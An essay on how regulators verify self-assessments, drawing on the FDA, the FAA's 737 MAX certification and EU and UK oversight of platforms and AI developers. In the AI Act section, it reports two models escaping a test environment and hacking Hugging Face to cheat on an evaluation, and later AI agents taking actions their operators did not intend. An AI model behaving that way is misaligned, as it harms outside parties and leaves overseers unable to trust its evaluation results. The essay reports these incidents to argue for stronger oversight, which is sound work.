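A standard drug review takes about a year, and the delay harms people who would have benefited from the drug. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents businesses that would bear the cost of the rules, but the FDA's past backlog shows the concern is reasonable.

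An institute could avoid some of the delay. Its testers wouldn't have to wait years for effects to appear, as drug testers do with patients, and they could begin work while the developer was still running its own tests. A rule that applied only at release would come too late for risks from models that developers use internally. For those risks, the closer parallel is the FDA's first check, which happens before the company gives the drug to any volunteers.

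### What would work without a licence

Most of these checks do not depend on a ban on unapproved products. For example, a developer and an institute could voluntarily agree in writing, before testing starts, which tests the developer will run and what result would count as a failure. The developer would then find it harder to drop an embarrassing test or redefine success.

Re-analysis and inspection require legal powers but not a licensing system. The law could require developers to submit the results of every test run, including failed and abandoned ones, in a format that the institute's statisticians can analyse. Inspectors could compare a sample of these results with the developer's original logs, much as FDA inspectors compare a trial database with medical records. The law could also require developers to report serious incidents after release, so that the institute could compare them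 with the original assessment.

A licence gives the regulator leverage that these powers do not. If the maker of the heart drug refuses to explain what happened to the 200 missing patients, the FDA can withhold approval. An AI developer in the same position could release its model while the institute was still asking for the data. The institute could announce that a claim remains unverified, or fine the developer for failing to supply evidence, but people would already be using the model.

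## How a checking body becomes ceremonial: aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers, like drug companies, need a regulator's approval before they can sell a new product in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could therefore have refused to approve the Boeing 737 MAX. It approved the aircraft in March 2017, and two of them crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software that the FAA did not properly understand. Boeing had made the software more powerful after assessing its safety.

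### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

A manufacturer has to show that its design meets the safety rules, and the FAA has to determine that it does. The law lets the FAA delegate much of this work to the manufacturer's employees. One Boeing engineer might design a control system, and another, also paid by Boeing but acting for the FAA, would review the test results and sign that the system complies.

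The FAA has delegated certification work for over 50 years, and its current programme for delegating to companies dates from 2005. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives three reasons for delegation: the FAA has a limited staff, manufacturers' engineers know their products best, and aircraft have become more complex. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

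Boeing had about 1,500 people in its delegated organisation, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a study by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 people, including 24 engineers, who also had to certify whatever the FAA had not delegated.

The FAA meant to delegate work on well-understood or low-risk designs so that its own engineers could concentrate on new and critical ones. On the 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016. It at first kept the safety documents for the software involved in the crashes, but later delegated those too.

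### The assumption about pilots

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit in a different position, which affects how the aircraft handles. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushes the nose down without any command from the pilot by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail. The aircraft has two sensors that measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS relied on only one.

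If the sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down unnecessarily. Boeing assumed that a pilot would recognise this within one second and respond within another three. The figures came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the figures, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer.

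Boeing had its own evidence against the assumption. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and found the condition "catastrophic".

The probability calculation was also questionable. Boeing classed a mistaken activation as "hazardous", so it had to show that the chance of one was no more than 1 in 10 million. It multiplied the chance of a system failure by 1 in 1,000, the chance that the aircraft would be in certain flight conditions at the time. A system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure could therefore pass. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation. A reviewer could have noticed this by following the arithmetic, which is only the second of the five levels of checking.

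### The redesign of March 2016

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, two senior managers approved a version that worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by as much as 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6 degrees. The table assumes that both versions move the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second.

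| | Original version | Redesigned version |
|---|---|---|
| Most it could move the stabiliser in one activation | 0.6° | 2.5° |
| Time to reach that limit | 2.2 seconds | 9.3 seconds |
| Movement if the pilot responds after 4 seconds | 0.6° | 1.1° |
| Movement if the pilot responds after 10 seconds | 0.6° | 2.5° |

With the redesigned version, a pilot who took ten seconds would face more than twice as much movement as one who took four. MCAS could also activate again after the pilot had corrected it. The assumption about pilots now mattered much more, but according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing did not redo its analysis of the effects of sensor failures. The chief project engineer, who had approved the redesign, later told the committee that he hadn't known MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

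The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed version. An FAA engineer who checked every line of those documents would have been reading about software that Boeing had since replaced. An AI developer's assessment can go out of date in the same way, for example if the developer gives a model new tools after testing it.

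### What Boeing told the FAA

The FAA knew that MCAS existed. Boeing told the House committee that it had repeatedly disclosed the software by name and called it new, and the committee accepts that some documents did so. But in June 2013, Boeing employees noted that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact", and planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed to the plan.

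Boeing had a financial reason to avoid extra training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots switching from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order, so the promise could have cost Boeing at least $200 million.

The department's inspector general found that the engineers responsible for certification did not know about the redesign, although FAA staff involved in flight testing did, Courthouse News reports. Boeing also failed to submit certification documents on the software's greater power to lower the nose, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020).

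Hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

Some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA asked the right questions about MCAS. In 2015, one asked whether a single faulty sensor could set it off. In 2016, one raised concerns about bad sensor data and repeated activation, but colleagues dismissed those concerns. At least four knew about the ten-second simulator result. The committee found no evidence that any of these employees told the FAA, and in some of these cases no rule required them to.

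Boeing's procedures told these employees to try to resolve problems internally before going to FAA experts. When Boeing surveyed them in November 2016, 39% of those who answered said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA also received a safety analysis that summarized the hazards but omitted many of the underlying assumptions, and it arrived too late to influence the design of MCAS. After the first crash, an FAA review concluded that an independent reviewer could not have assessed the software properly from the safety document alone.

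### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this step in the maintenance log. The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

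The FAA then issued emergency instructions for pilots, which did not mention MCAS, and let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Two senior Republicans on the House committee had made the same point in a statement carried by AJOT, adding that the FAA and Boeing needed to re-evaluate their assumptions. The committee's Democratic staff took the crashes of a compliant aircraft as proof that the system was fundamentally flawed. Both sides can be right about the process, because officials can complete every required step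 without testing the assumption on which the safety case depends.

### The case for delegation

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays sufficiently involved. It did not call for an end to the practice, which most aviation authorities use. On the 737 MAX, the FAA knew too little about MCAS and may have had too few specialists.

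Aviation's safety record also supports the practice. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death. Worldwide, airliners had about one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years.

This is good evidence that aviation as a whole is safe, but weaker evidence for delegation, because pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also prevent crashes. The American figure excludes both 737 MAX crashes because foreign airlines operated the flights. Still, the FAA delegated work throughout decades of improvement, so delegation is compatible with a high level of safety. An AI safety institute that let developers check themselves could not cite a comparable record.

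### The 2020 reform law

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including information about systems that move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each employee whom a manufacturer chooses to act on the FAA's behalf, and managers who interfere with these employees face civil penalties. The FAA may not delegate decisions on critical design features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond.

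These changes address several of the failures in the MCAS case, but the employees still work for the manufacturer. An expert panel created under the law reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit in a way that reduced opportunities for retaliation, but warned that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions.

In 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years. That September, it also let Boeing resume issuing safety certificates for some newly built 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. The FAA had taken over this work for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022.

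The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021) urged the FAA to implement the law without delay. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but the inspector general still lists two as open. One of the two concerns the rule for certifying changes to existing aircraft. Under that rule, the FAA assessed the 737 MAX partly against requirements from 1967. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the process did not adequately cover how new and old systems work together.

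### Ritual, symbols and capture

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argues that checking can become ceremonial because auditors often examine an organisation's system of controls instead of the work itself. Their approval reassures the public even if nobody knows how well the audit detects problems. The FAA's oversight of delegated work fits this description, because its findings often concerned minor matters such as paperwork errors. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a similar tendency in American administrative law, where overseers increasingly relied on "procedural proxies" instead of judging the substance of agencies' decisions.

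The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that American employers responded to civil rights law by setting up anti-discrimination policies, compliance offices and complaint procedures, which judges came to accept as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked. She called this symbolic compliance. Boeing likewise had a large compliance organisation and rules against undue pressure, but many of its employees still felt pressure. But the organisation was not only symbolic, because some of its staff identified the dangers of MCAS before the crashes.

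The House committee accused the FAA of regulatory capture, meaning that the agency had come to serve the industry it oversees. FAA managers had overruled their own experts' safety objections to a rudder cable on the 737 MAX and to lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey from 2020, 56% of the FAA's aircraft certification staff said there was too much outside influence on the agency and that this was affecting safety. Critics of the FDA's user fees make a similar accusation of regulatory capture.

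Regulatory capture explains the MCAS case less well, because officials could not side with Boeing on a redesign they did not know about. Capture might explain why the FAA delegated the safety documents, but so might a shortage of engineers. The remedy depends on the cause, because hiring more engineers would help an overstretched regulator, but a captured one could overrule them. A body can also be ceremonial without being captured. New York City's department, for example, seems to have missed likely violations in employers' bias audits largely because its methods were poor.

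### Signs of a ceremonial body

These accounts suggest several signs that outsiders could look for, provided the body publishes the necessary records.

| Sign | What to count | In the 737 MAX case |
|---|---|---|
| No serious findings | Reviews that made a firm change its product or its claims | FAA findings on delegated work often concerned paperwork |
| No re-testing | Test results and assumptions that the body checked for itself | No studies supported the four-second response |
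| Late reviews | Reviews finished after launch, or too late to change the design | The hazard summary arrived too late to influence MCAS |
| Outdated assessments | Major changes since the last revision | Key documents left out the low-speed version |
| Dependent staff | Reviewers whose pay or promotion the firm controls | Boeing employed the people acting for the FAA |
| Overruled experts | Safety objections that managers rejected | Managers rejected the rudder cable objection |
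| No consequences | Confirmed breaches that led to a penalty or a refusal | The FAA had not penalised a known breach by September 2020 |

That breach concerned a warning that tells pilots when the two angle sensors disagree. In August 2017, Boeing realised that the warning, which the approved design required, did not work on most 737 MAX aircraft. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed to postpone the repair until 2020, and Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines about the fault until after the Lion Air crash. DeFazio and Larsen (2022), the congressmen who had led the House investigation, were still complaining that the FAA was reluctant to consider civil enforcement over the 737 MAX.

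These signs can mislead, because a body may report few serious problems when the firms it checks do careful work, and a body that wants to look strict can pad its reports with trivial findings. Its overseers could test it more directly by having a second team repeat a sample of its reviews, as the state auditors did in New York. They could also work with a firm to plant ten known errors in an assessment. If the reviewers found only two, their clean reports on other assessments would be weak evidence that those assessments were sound.

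## The European Union's checks on platforms and AI models

The European Union requires the largest online platforms to assess their own risks and pay an outside auditor to check their compliance. The auditors depend on these firms for their pay, as the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA depended on Boeing. But the European Commission, the EU's executive, also supervises the platforms and can demand evidence itself and impose large fines. Since August 2026, it has had some of the same powers over developers of general-purpose AI models.

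### What large platforms have to do

The platform rules are in the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Article 34 requires these firms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children's rights. They must do this every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. They must then reduce the risks they find.

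The law, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires the assessment to cover the platform's recommendation algorithms, content moderation and advertising. The platform must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the Commission on request.

Suppose a video platform says that it recommends self-harm videos to fewer than 1 in 10,000 teenagers a month. The Commission can ask for the documents behind this figure, which might show that the platform counted only videos its own filter had caught. Commission officials can also interview staff, inspect the platform's offices, and order the platform to explain its algorithms and open its databases. With that access, they could make their own count of the videos.

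A platform risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the DSA, and up to 1% for giving the Commission false or incomplete information.

### Audits that the platforms pay for

At least once a year, each platform must pay an independent organisation to audit its compliance with the DSA. The auditor's fee must not depend on the result, and the auditor must not have recently sold the platform other services related to the audit. But the platform chooses the auditor without needing the Commission's approval, whereas British financial regulators must nominate or approve the expert who reviews a bank.

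*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets rules for these audits and allows auditors to test a platform's algorithms as well as read its documents. According to the European Commission's *Q&A on risk assessment reports, audit reports and audit implementation reports*, platforms must publish the audit reports, their risk assessments and their responses to the auditors' recommendations. They can remove confidential information from the public versions, but the Commission gets the full ones.

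Platforms published the first audits in late 2024. Auditors gave some platforms negative conclusions on individual duties. But in several reports, they reached no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, often the most important ones.

The DSA's vague wording also limits what an audit can establish. For example, it requires platforms to assess negative effects on "civic discourse" but doesn't specify how to measure civic discourse or what level of harm would count as a failure. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* calls the law's list of topics broad and ambiguous. An auditor can confirm that a platform held the right meetings and recorded its reasoning, but has no agreed standard for judging its conclusion wrong. Civil society groups that read the first risk assessments complained that the platforms said little about the risks of their own design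 and gave few figures to show whether their safeguards worked.

Vague terms do have an advantage, because they can cover harmful features that the EU could not have listed in advance. The Commission relied on this in its first completed case, which concerned a feature that did not exist when the law passed.

### TikTok Lite

In April 2024, TikTok released TikTok Lite, a version of its app that uses less data, in France and Spain. Users could earn points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and exchange the points for gift cards. ABC News' *TikTok agrees to withdraw rewards feature after EU raised concerns* reports that TikTok limited the rewards to adults and to the equivalent of one euro a day.

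The Commission worried that the rewards could be addictive and asked TikTok for the risk assessment it should have done before the launch. TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April, the Commission opened formal proceedings and ordered TikTok to submit the assessment by the next day. SCL's *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok regarding Tiktok Lite* reports that the Commission threatened a fine of up to 1% of annual turnover, plus daily penalties, if TikTok did not comply. The Commission also planned to suspend the rewards while it investigated.

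TikTok submitted a report on 23 April, according to DW's *TikTok meets EU deadline over reward-to-watch feature* (2024), and soon suspended the rewards voluntarily. On 5 August, it made a binding promise to withdraw them permanently from the EU and not to launch a similar scheme. The Commission then closed the case, 105 days after opening it. Silicon UK's *TikTok Withdraws Rewards Programme From EU After DSA Probe* notes that TikTok did not admit breaking the law.

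The Commission acted quickly partly because it needed only a completeness check to show that TikTok had launched the feature without submitting an assessment. It closed the case without ruling on whether the rewards were addictive or whether TikTok's later report was accurate. If TikTok had filed a thin but complete assessment before the launch, the Commission would have had to argue about its quality, and the rewards might have run for much longer.

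The threat of suspension probably mattered more than the threatened fine, because TikTok could have paid a fine and kept the feature. New York City's department has no comparable way to stop an employer from using a hiring tool during an investigation.

### Later cases

In July 2025, the European Commission issued preliminary findings that the online marketplace Temu's 2024 risk assessment was inaccurate because it relied on general industry information instead of details about Temu's own marketplace. The Commission had used mystery shoppers, who found that customers were very likely to come across products that broke EU rules, such as unsafe baby toys. The findings are not a ruling, and Temu can contest them, but they show that a regulator can test a self-assessment without the firm's cooperation if the harm is visible to customers.

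In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, charging the social network X €120 million for its misleading blue checkmarks, its incomplete database of advertisements, and the obstacles it placed in front of researchers who wanted public data. None of these breaches was a false risk assessment, but the last two affect verification because researchers need the data to check what a platform writes about itself.

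In January 2026, the Commission opened another investigation into X after its AI tool Grok produced sexually explicit images of real people, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Among other things, the Commission is examining whether X assessed the risks of Grok before adding its features to the platform.

### The supervisory fee

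The largest platforms pay for their own supervision, as banks do. The Commission divides its estimated costs among them, mainly by average monthly users. Article 43 of the DSA caps each provider's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous year. A provider with a net income of €20 billion would pay at most €10 million, and one that made a loss would pay nothing, however much supervision it needed. Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reports that Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024.

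Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees, for 2023, and the General Court annulled both in September 2025 (*TikTok Technology v Commission*, 2025, and a parallel judgment for Meta). The Commission had set out its method for counting users in the same decisions that set each firm's fee. The court held that the method belonged in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and the member states can block.

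The firms still had to pay, because the court kept the annulled decisions in force for up to 12 months after the judgments became final so that the Commission could redo them properly. The court also accepted that the Commission could use a common counting method, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The judges did not decide whether the Commission could fairly rely on outside data about user numbers (Tar and Newman, 2025, *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*).

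A government that wants AI developers to fund an institute could avoid this dispute by putting the fee formula in the law itself. It should probably also avoid capping fees based on profit, because a fast-growing developer can lose money for years while it builds models that need close supervision. Under the DSA's formula, that developer would pay nothing.

### Three documents under the AI Act

The EU amended the AI Act with a law known as the digital omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The law postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, to August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities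 among the reasons.

The amended Act requires three kinds of self-assessment. It calls the developer of a system or model its "provider".

| Document | Author | Recipient | Who can test it | Maximum fine for breaching the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Deployer of certain high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority | The same authority | Left to national law |
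| Conformity assessment | Provider of a high-risk system | Usually nobody, unless an authority asks | National authority, or the Commission for some systems | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Safety and security report | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The Commission's AI Office | The AI Office and experts it appoints | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

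#### The deployer's assessment

In the fundamental rights assessment, a deployer must describe how it will use the system, whom it could harm and how, what human oversight it has arranged, and what it will do if something goes wrong. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has published a draft template and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version, send the results to the national authority and update them when circumstances change.

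The lender in the earlier example would have to describe its loan officer's review of rejected applicants, because that is human oversight. But error rates are not expressly among the required contents, so the lender might leave out the disputed 12%.

The Act is also weak on penalties for false assessments. Deployers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching their general duties under Article 26, but this fine does not cover the assessment required by Article 27. Each country has to decide the penalty for breaching that article. A separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover applies to false information that a firm gives "in reply to a request". A deployer that files a false assessment unprompted could argue that nobody had requested it. An authority could close this gap by asking the deployer in writing for the records behind its claims.

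For a regulated lender, the authority will normally be the country's financial supervisor, which may already inspect its risk models. A hospital or welfare agency may have to deal with a newer body. According to a Chinese news report, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), only eight of the 27 member states had named their single point of contact to the Commission by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. Until these authorities have staff who can question an assessment, deployers will in effect be submitting assessments without review.

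#### The provider's conformity assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most stand-alone systems, including those for lending and hiring, the provider does this itself. It compiles technical documentation, signs a declaration of compliance, and registers the system in an EU database. Some biometric systems and many regulated products need an outside body's approval, but under the omnibus, AI in a product does not automatically trigger such a review.

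If the lender built its own model, it is both provider and deployer and must write both documents. The technical documentation must cover the model's accuracy for particular groups, so the 12% would appear there. The lender would keep the technical documentation in its own files and send the authority only the document about the loan officer.

An authority that suspects a problem can demand the technical documentation and the data the provider used to train and test the model. It can also get the source code, but only after trying other methods and finding them insufficient. An official with this access could repeat the lender's test with the missing files included and find the 21%, but she would first need a reason to look, such as complaints from rejected applicants.

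A provider can also decide that its system is not high-risk, even if the Act normally treats that category of system as high-risk. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system, but the omnibus cut the information it has to register. Providers will have the same incentive that Dutch agencies had to label their systems "minimal risk". Authorities can ask for the reasoning and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

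#### The safety report on a general-purpose model

The third document concerns the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". Their providers must test them, secure them against theft, report serious incidents and reduce the risk of large-scale harms, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. These duties have applied since August 2025, so the delay for high-risk systems does not affect them.

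Most large developers follow a voluntary code of practice, which commits them to sending the AI Office a safety and security report, the EU's version of a risk report, when they release a model. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. A developer that rejects the code must still meet the legal duties and show in some other way that it does.

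This is the only one of the three documents that automatically goes to a body with its own staff for testing frontier models, the AI Office. The Office can compare reports from several developers and notice, for example, that one skipped a test all the others ran.

An incident in July 2026 showed why reading these reports is not enough. Two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they did so to cheat on their evaluation. If nobody had noticed, the developer could have reported a meaningless score in good faith. To detect such cheating, a checker would need the test's logs as well as its result.

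### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office, part of the Commission, has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The omnibus also put it in charge of AI systems whose provider, or another firm in the same group, developed the underlying model, and of AI built into very large platforms. The Commission can therefore supervise a tool like Grok under both laws.

The office can require a developer to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

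Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that the Commission can fine a developer just for refusing to provide information or blocking an evaluation. These powers had not yet taken effect in spring 2026, when OpenAI voluntarily gave the Commission access to a new model but the Commission waited months for access to Anthropic's Mythos. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesperson said the office would ensure it got access, if needed, once its powers took effect.

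But the Act does not let officials enter the offices of a general-purpose model's developer, whereas the Commission can enter a platform's offices and the ECB enters a bank's. The AI Office can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack. If the developer ran four such tests and reported one, however, the Office has to ask for the other three, and officials may not know they exist. A developer that conceals them risks a fine for giving incomplete information, but only if someone discovers the concealment.

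Whistleblowers could reveal problems to the AI Office through a confidential channel it has launched for people who work with AI developers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The channel lets an engineer go straight to the regulator, whereas Boeing told its delegated employees to raise problems internally first.

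### The first four months

The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", meetings in which officials question a developer about its practices. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls them "a first tool of choice" and says that the office may use its formal powers when dialogue is not enough. The meetings are a sensible way to learn about a new technology, and developers may explain more in person than in a letter from their lawyers. However, outsiders can't tell whether the meetings change anything.

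On 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU and saw the process from their side, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties. The Commission did not name the recipients. It skipped some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

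After further incidents involving AI agents, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that developers should "get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a possible recall over specific incidents. By late November, it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

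These questions are about evidence and go beyond what the safety reports contain, but they came after the harm. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) points out that it is also unclear whether the Act covers such incidents. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and a developer could argue that an escape from a test environment falls under this exemption. But some duties begin before release, such as the duty to notify the Commission once a developer knows that it is building one of the most advanced models. The exemption also does not obviously cover a model that is already on the market. The answer matters because developers do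 much of their riskiest testing on models that the public cannot yet use.

The Commission is still writing the procedures for imposing fines. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the Commission five years to fine a developer for a breach. Any of six investigative steps would restart the five years, up to a total of ten. Long deadlines help a small office that cannot investigate everything at once. They do little to protect the public from a dangerous model in the meantime, so the power to restrict a model matters more.

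In an open letter summarised by Uuk, organisations and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, have urged EU leaders to go beyond information requests and use evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They argue that the Act's most demanding duties still depend on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify developers' claims about test results and the amount of computing power used.

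### Staff and budget

In July 2026, the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, a Commission official told Soares. Two teams do most of the enforcement, with 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Other counts from the same summer differ by one or two. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts.

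If a thorough review of a frontier model took nearly four staff-years, as the FDA's average review of a new drug does, the AI safety team could complete about ten a year, with nobody left to answer whistleblowers, investigate incidents or read the reports on other models. Reviews could be shorter, but developers release models more often than most drug companies release drugs.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain also helped write the open letter, so it has a stake in stronger enforcement. Its figure is still small compared with the PRA's staff of well over a thousand, though the PRA supervises far more firms.

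The office is also short of money. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put its 2025 budget at €46.5 million, less than half of what the British institute started with, and reported that at least two employees had left for that institute. The omnibus directs the Commission to give the office "adequate" resources and enough permanent technical experts, but doesn't specify an amount. The EU's general budget would fund the 38 new posts, so the office has to compete with other EU programmes for money, whereas the officials who supervise platforms can charge the firms.

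With so few people, the office has to choose its cases carefully. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stronger enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. This would probably catch more serious problems than a light check of every developer, but it would leave smaller developers' safety reports largely unverified unless the office examined a few of them at random each year.

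## National institutes in the United Kingdom and South Korea

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists, while the AI safety team at the EU's AI Office has 38 people. But no law requires developers to show the British institute anything. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, provides for a national institute and lets officials enter a firm's offices, but it only calls on most firms to try to assess their systems' impact.

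### What the British institute does

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the British government. It says its staff test leading models before and after release. They study whether a model can help with a cyberattack, how well its safeguards prevent misuse, whether it behaves as intended, and whether it could copy itself or do AI research on its own. They have evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA, a think tank. The institute also gives away many of its testing tools, and several other national institutes use its main one, Inspect.

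These tests can contradict a developer's risk report. If a developer writes that its safeguards stop people from using a model to build biological weapons, the institute's staff can try to get round those safeguards. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the staff found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have let users get round such safeguards, and CEPA reports that all were fixed before the release.

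This re-testing doesn't show whether the developer had already found a weakness and left it out of its report. The institute says companies give it "privileged access" to how they develop models, but the companies decide how much access to give.

Test results also go out of date quickly. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a September statement to Parliament, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the institute's research on hacking showed that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan, 2026). The newest models were well above that trend. At that rate, the length grows more than fivefold in a year, so a risk report that relies on last year's tests could badly understate what the current model can do.

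Testing also carries risks. Over the summer of 2026, several organisations, including the institute according to Narayan, reported that AI agents had taken consequential actions their operators did not intend. A law that let the institute demand unreleased models would therefore also have to require it to contain them.

### Staff, pay and budget

The institute puts its funding at £66 million per financial year and has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026, HM Treasury promised it another £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports that the money was part of a Budget that gave more than £700 million to AI safety and British technology firms.

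The Treasury's announcement does not specify what period the £120 million covers. Spread over three years, it would raise the institute's annual budget to about £106 million. That is less than a third of what the PRA spends supervising British banks and insurers, but the PRA oversees far more firms.

The UK institute pays less than the private sector. In 2025, its advertisements for technical jobs offered roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, including an allowance on top of normal civil service pay. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it has still been good at bringing top technical people into government. One of its research directors came from Google DeepMind, and its vice-chair used to lead OpenAI's governance team.

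People who have worked at a developer know where to look for problems, and developers may find them easier to talk to. But these staff may also hope to return to a developer, so an institute that judged developers' assessments would need to limit which jobs its staff can take after they leave, as the European Central Bank does.

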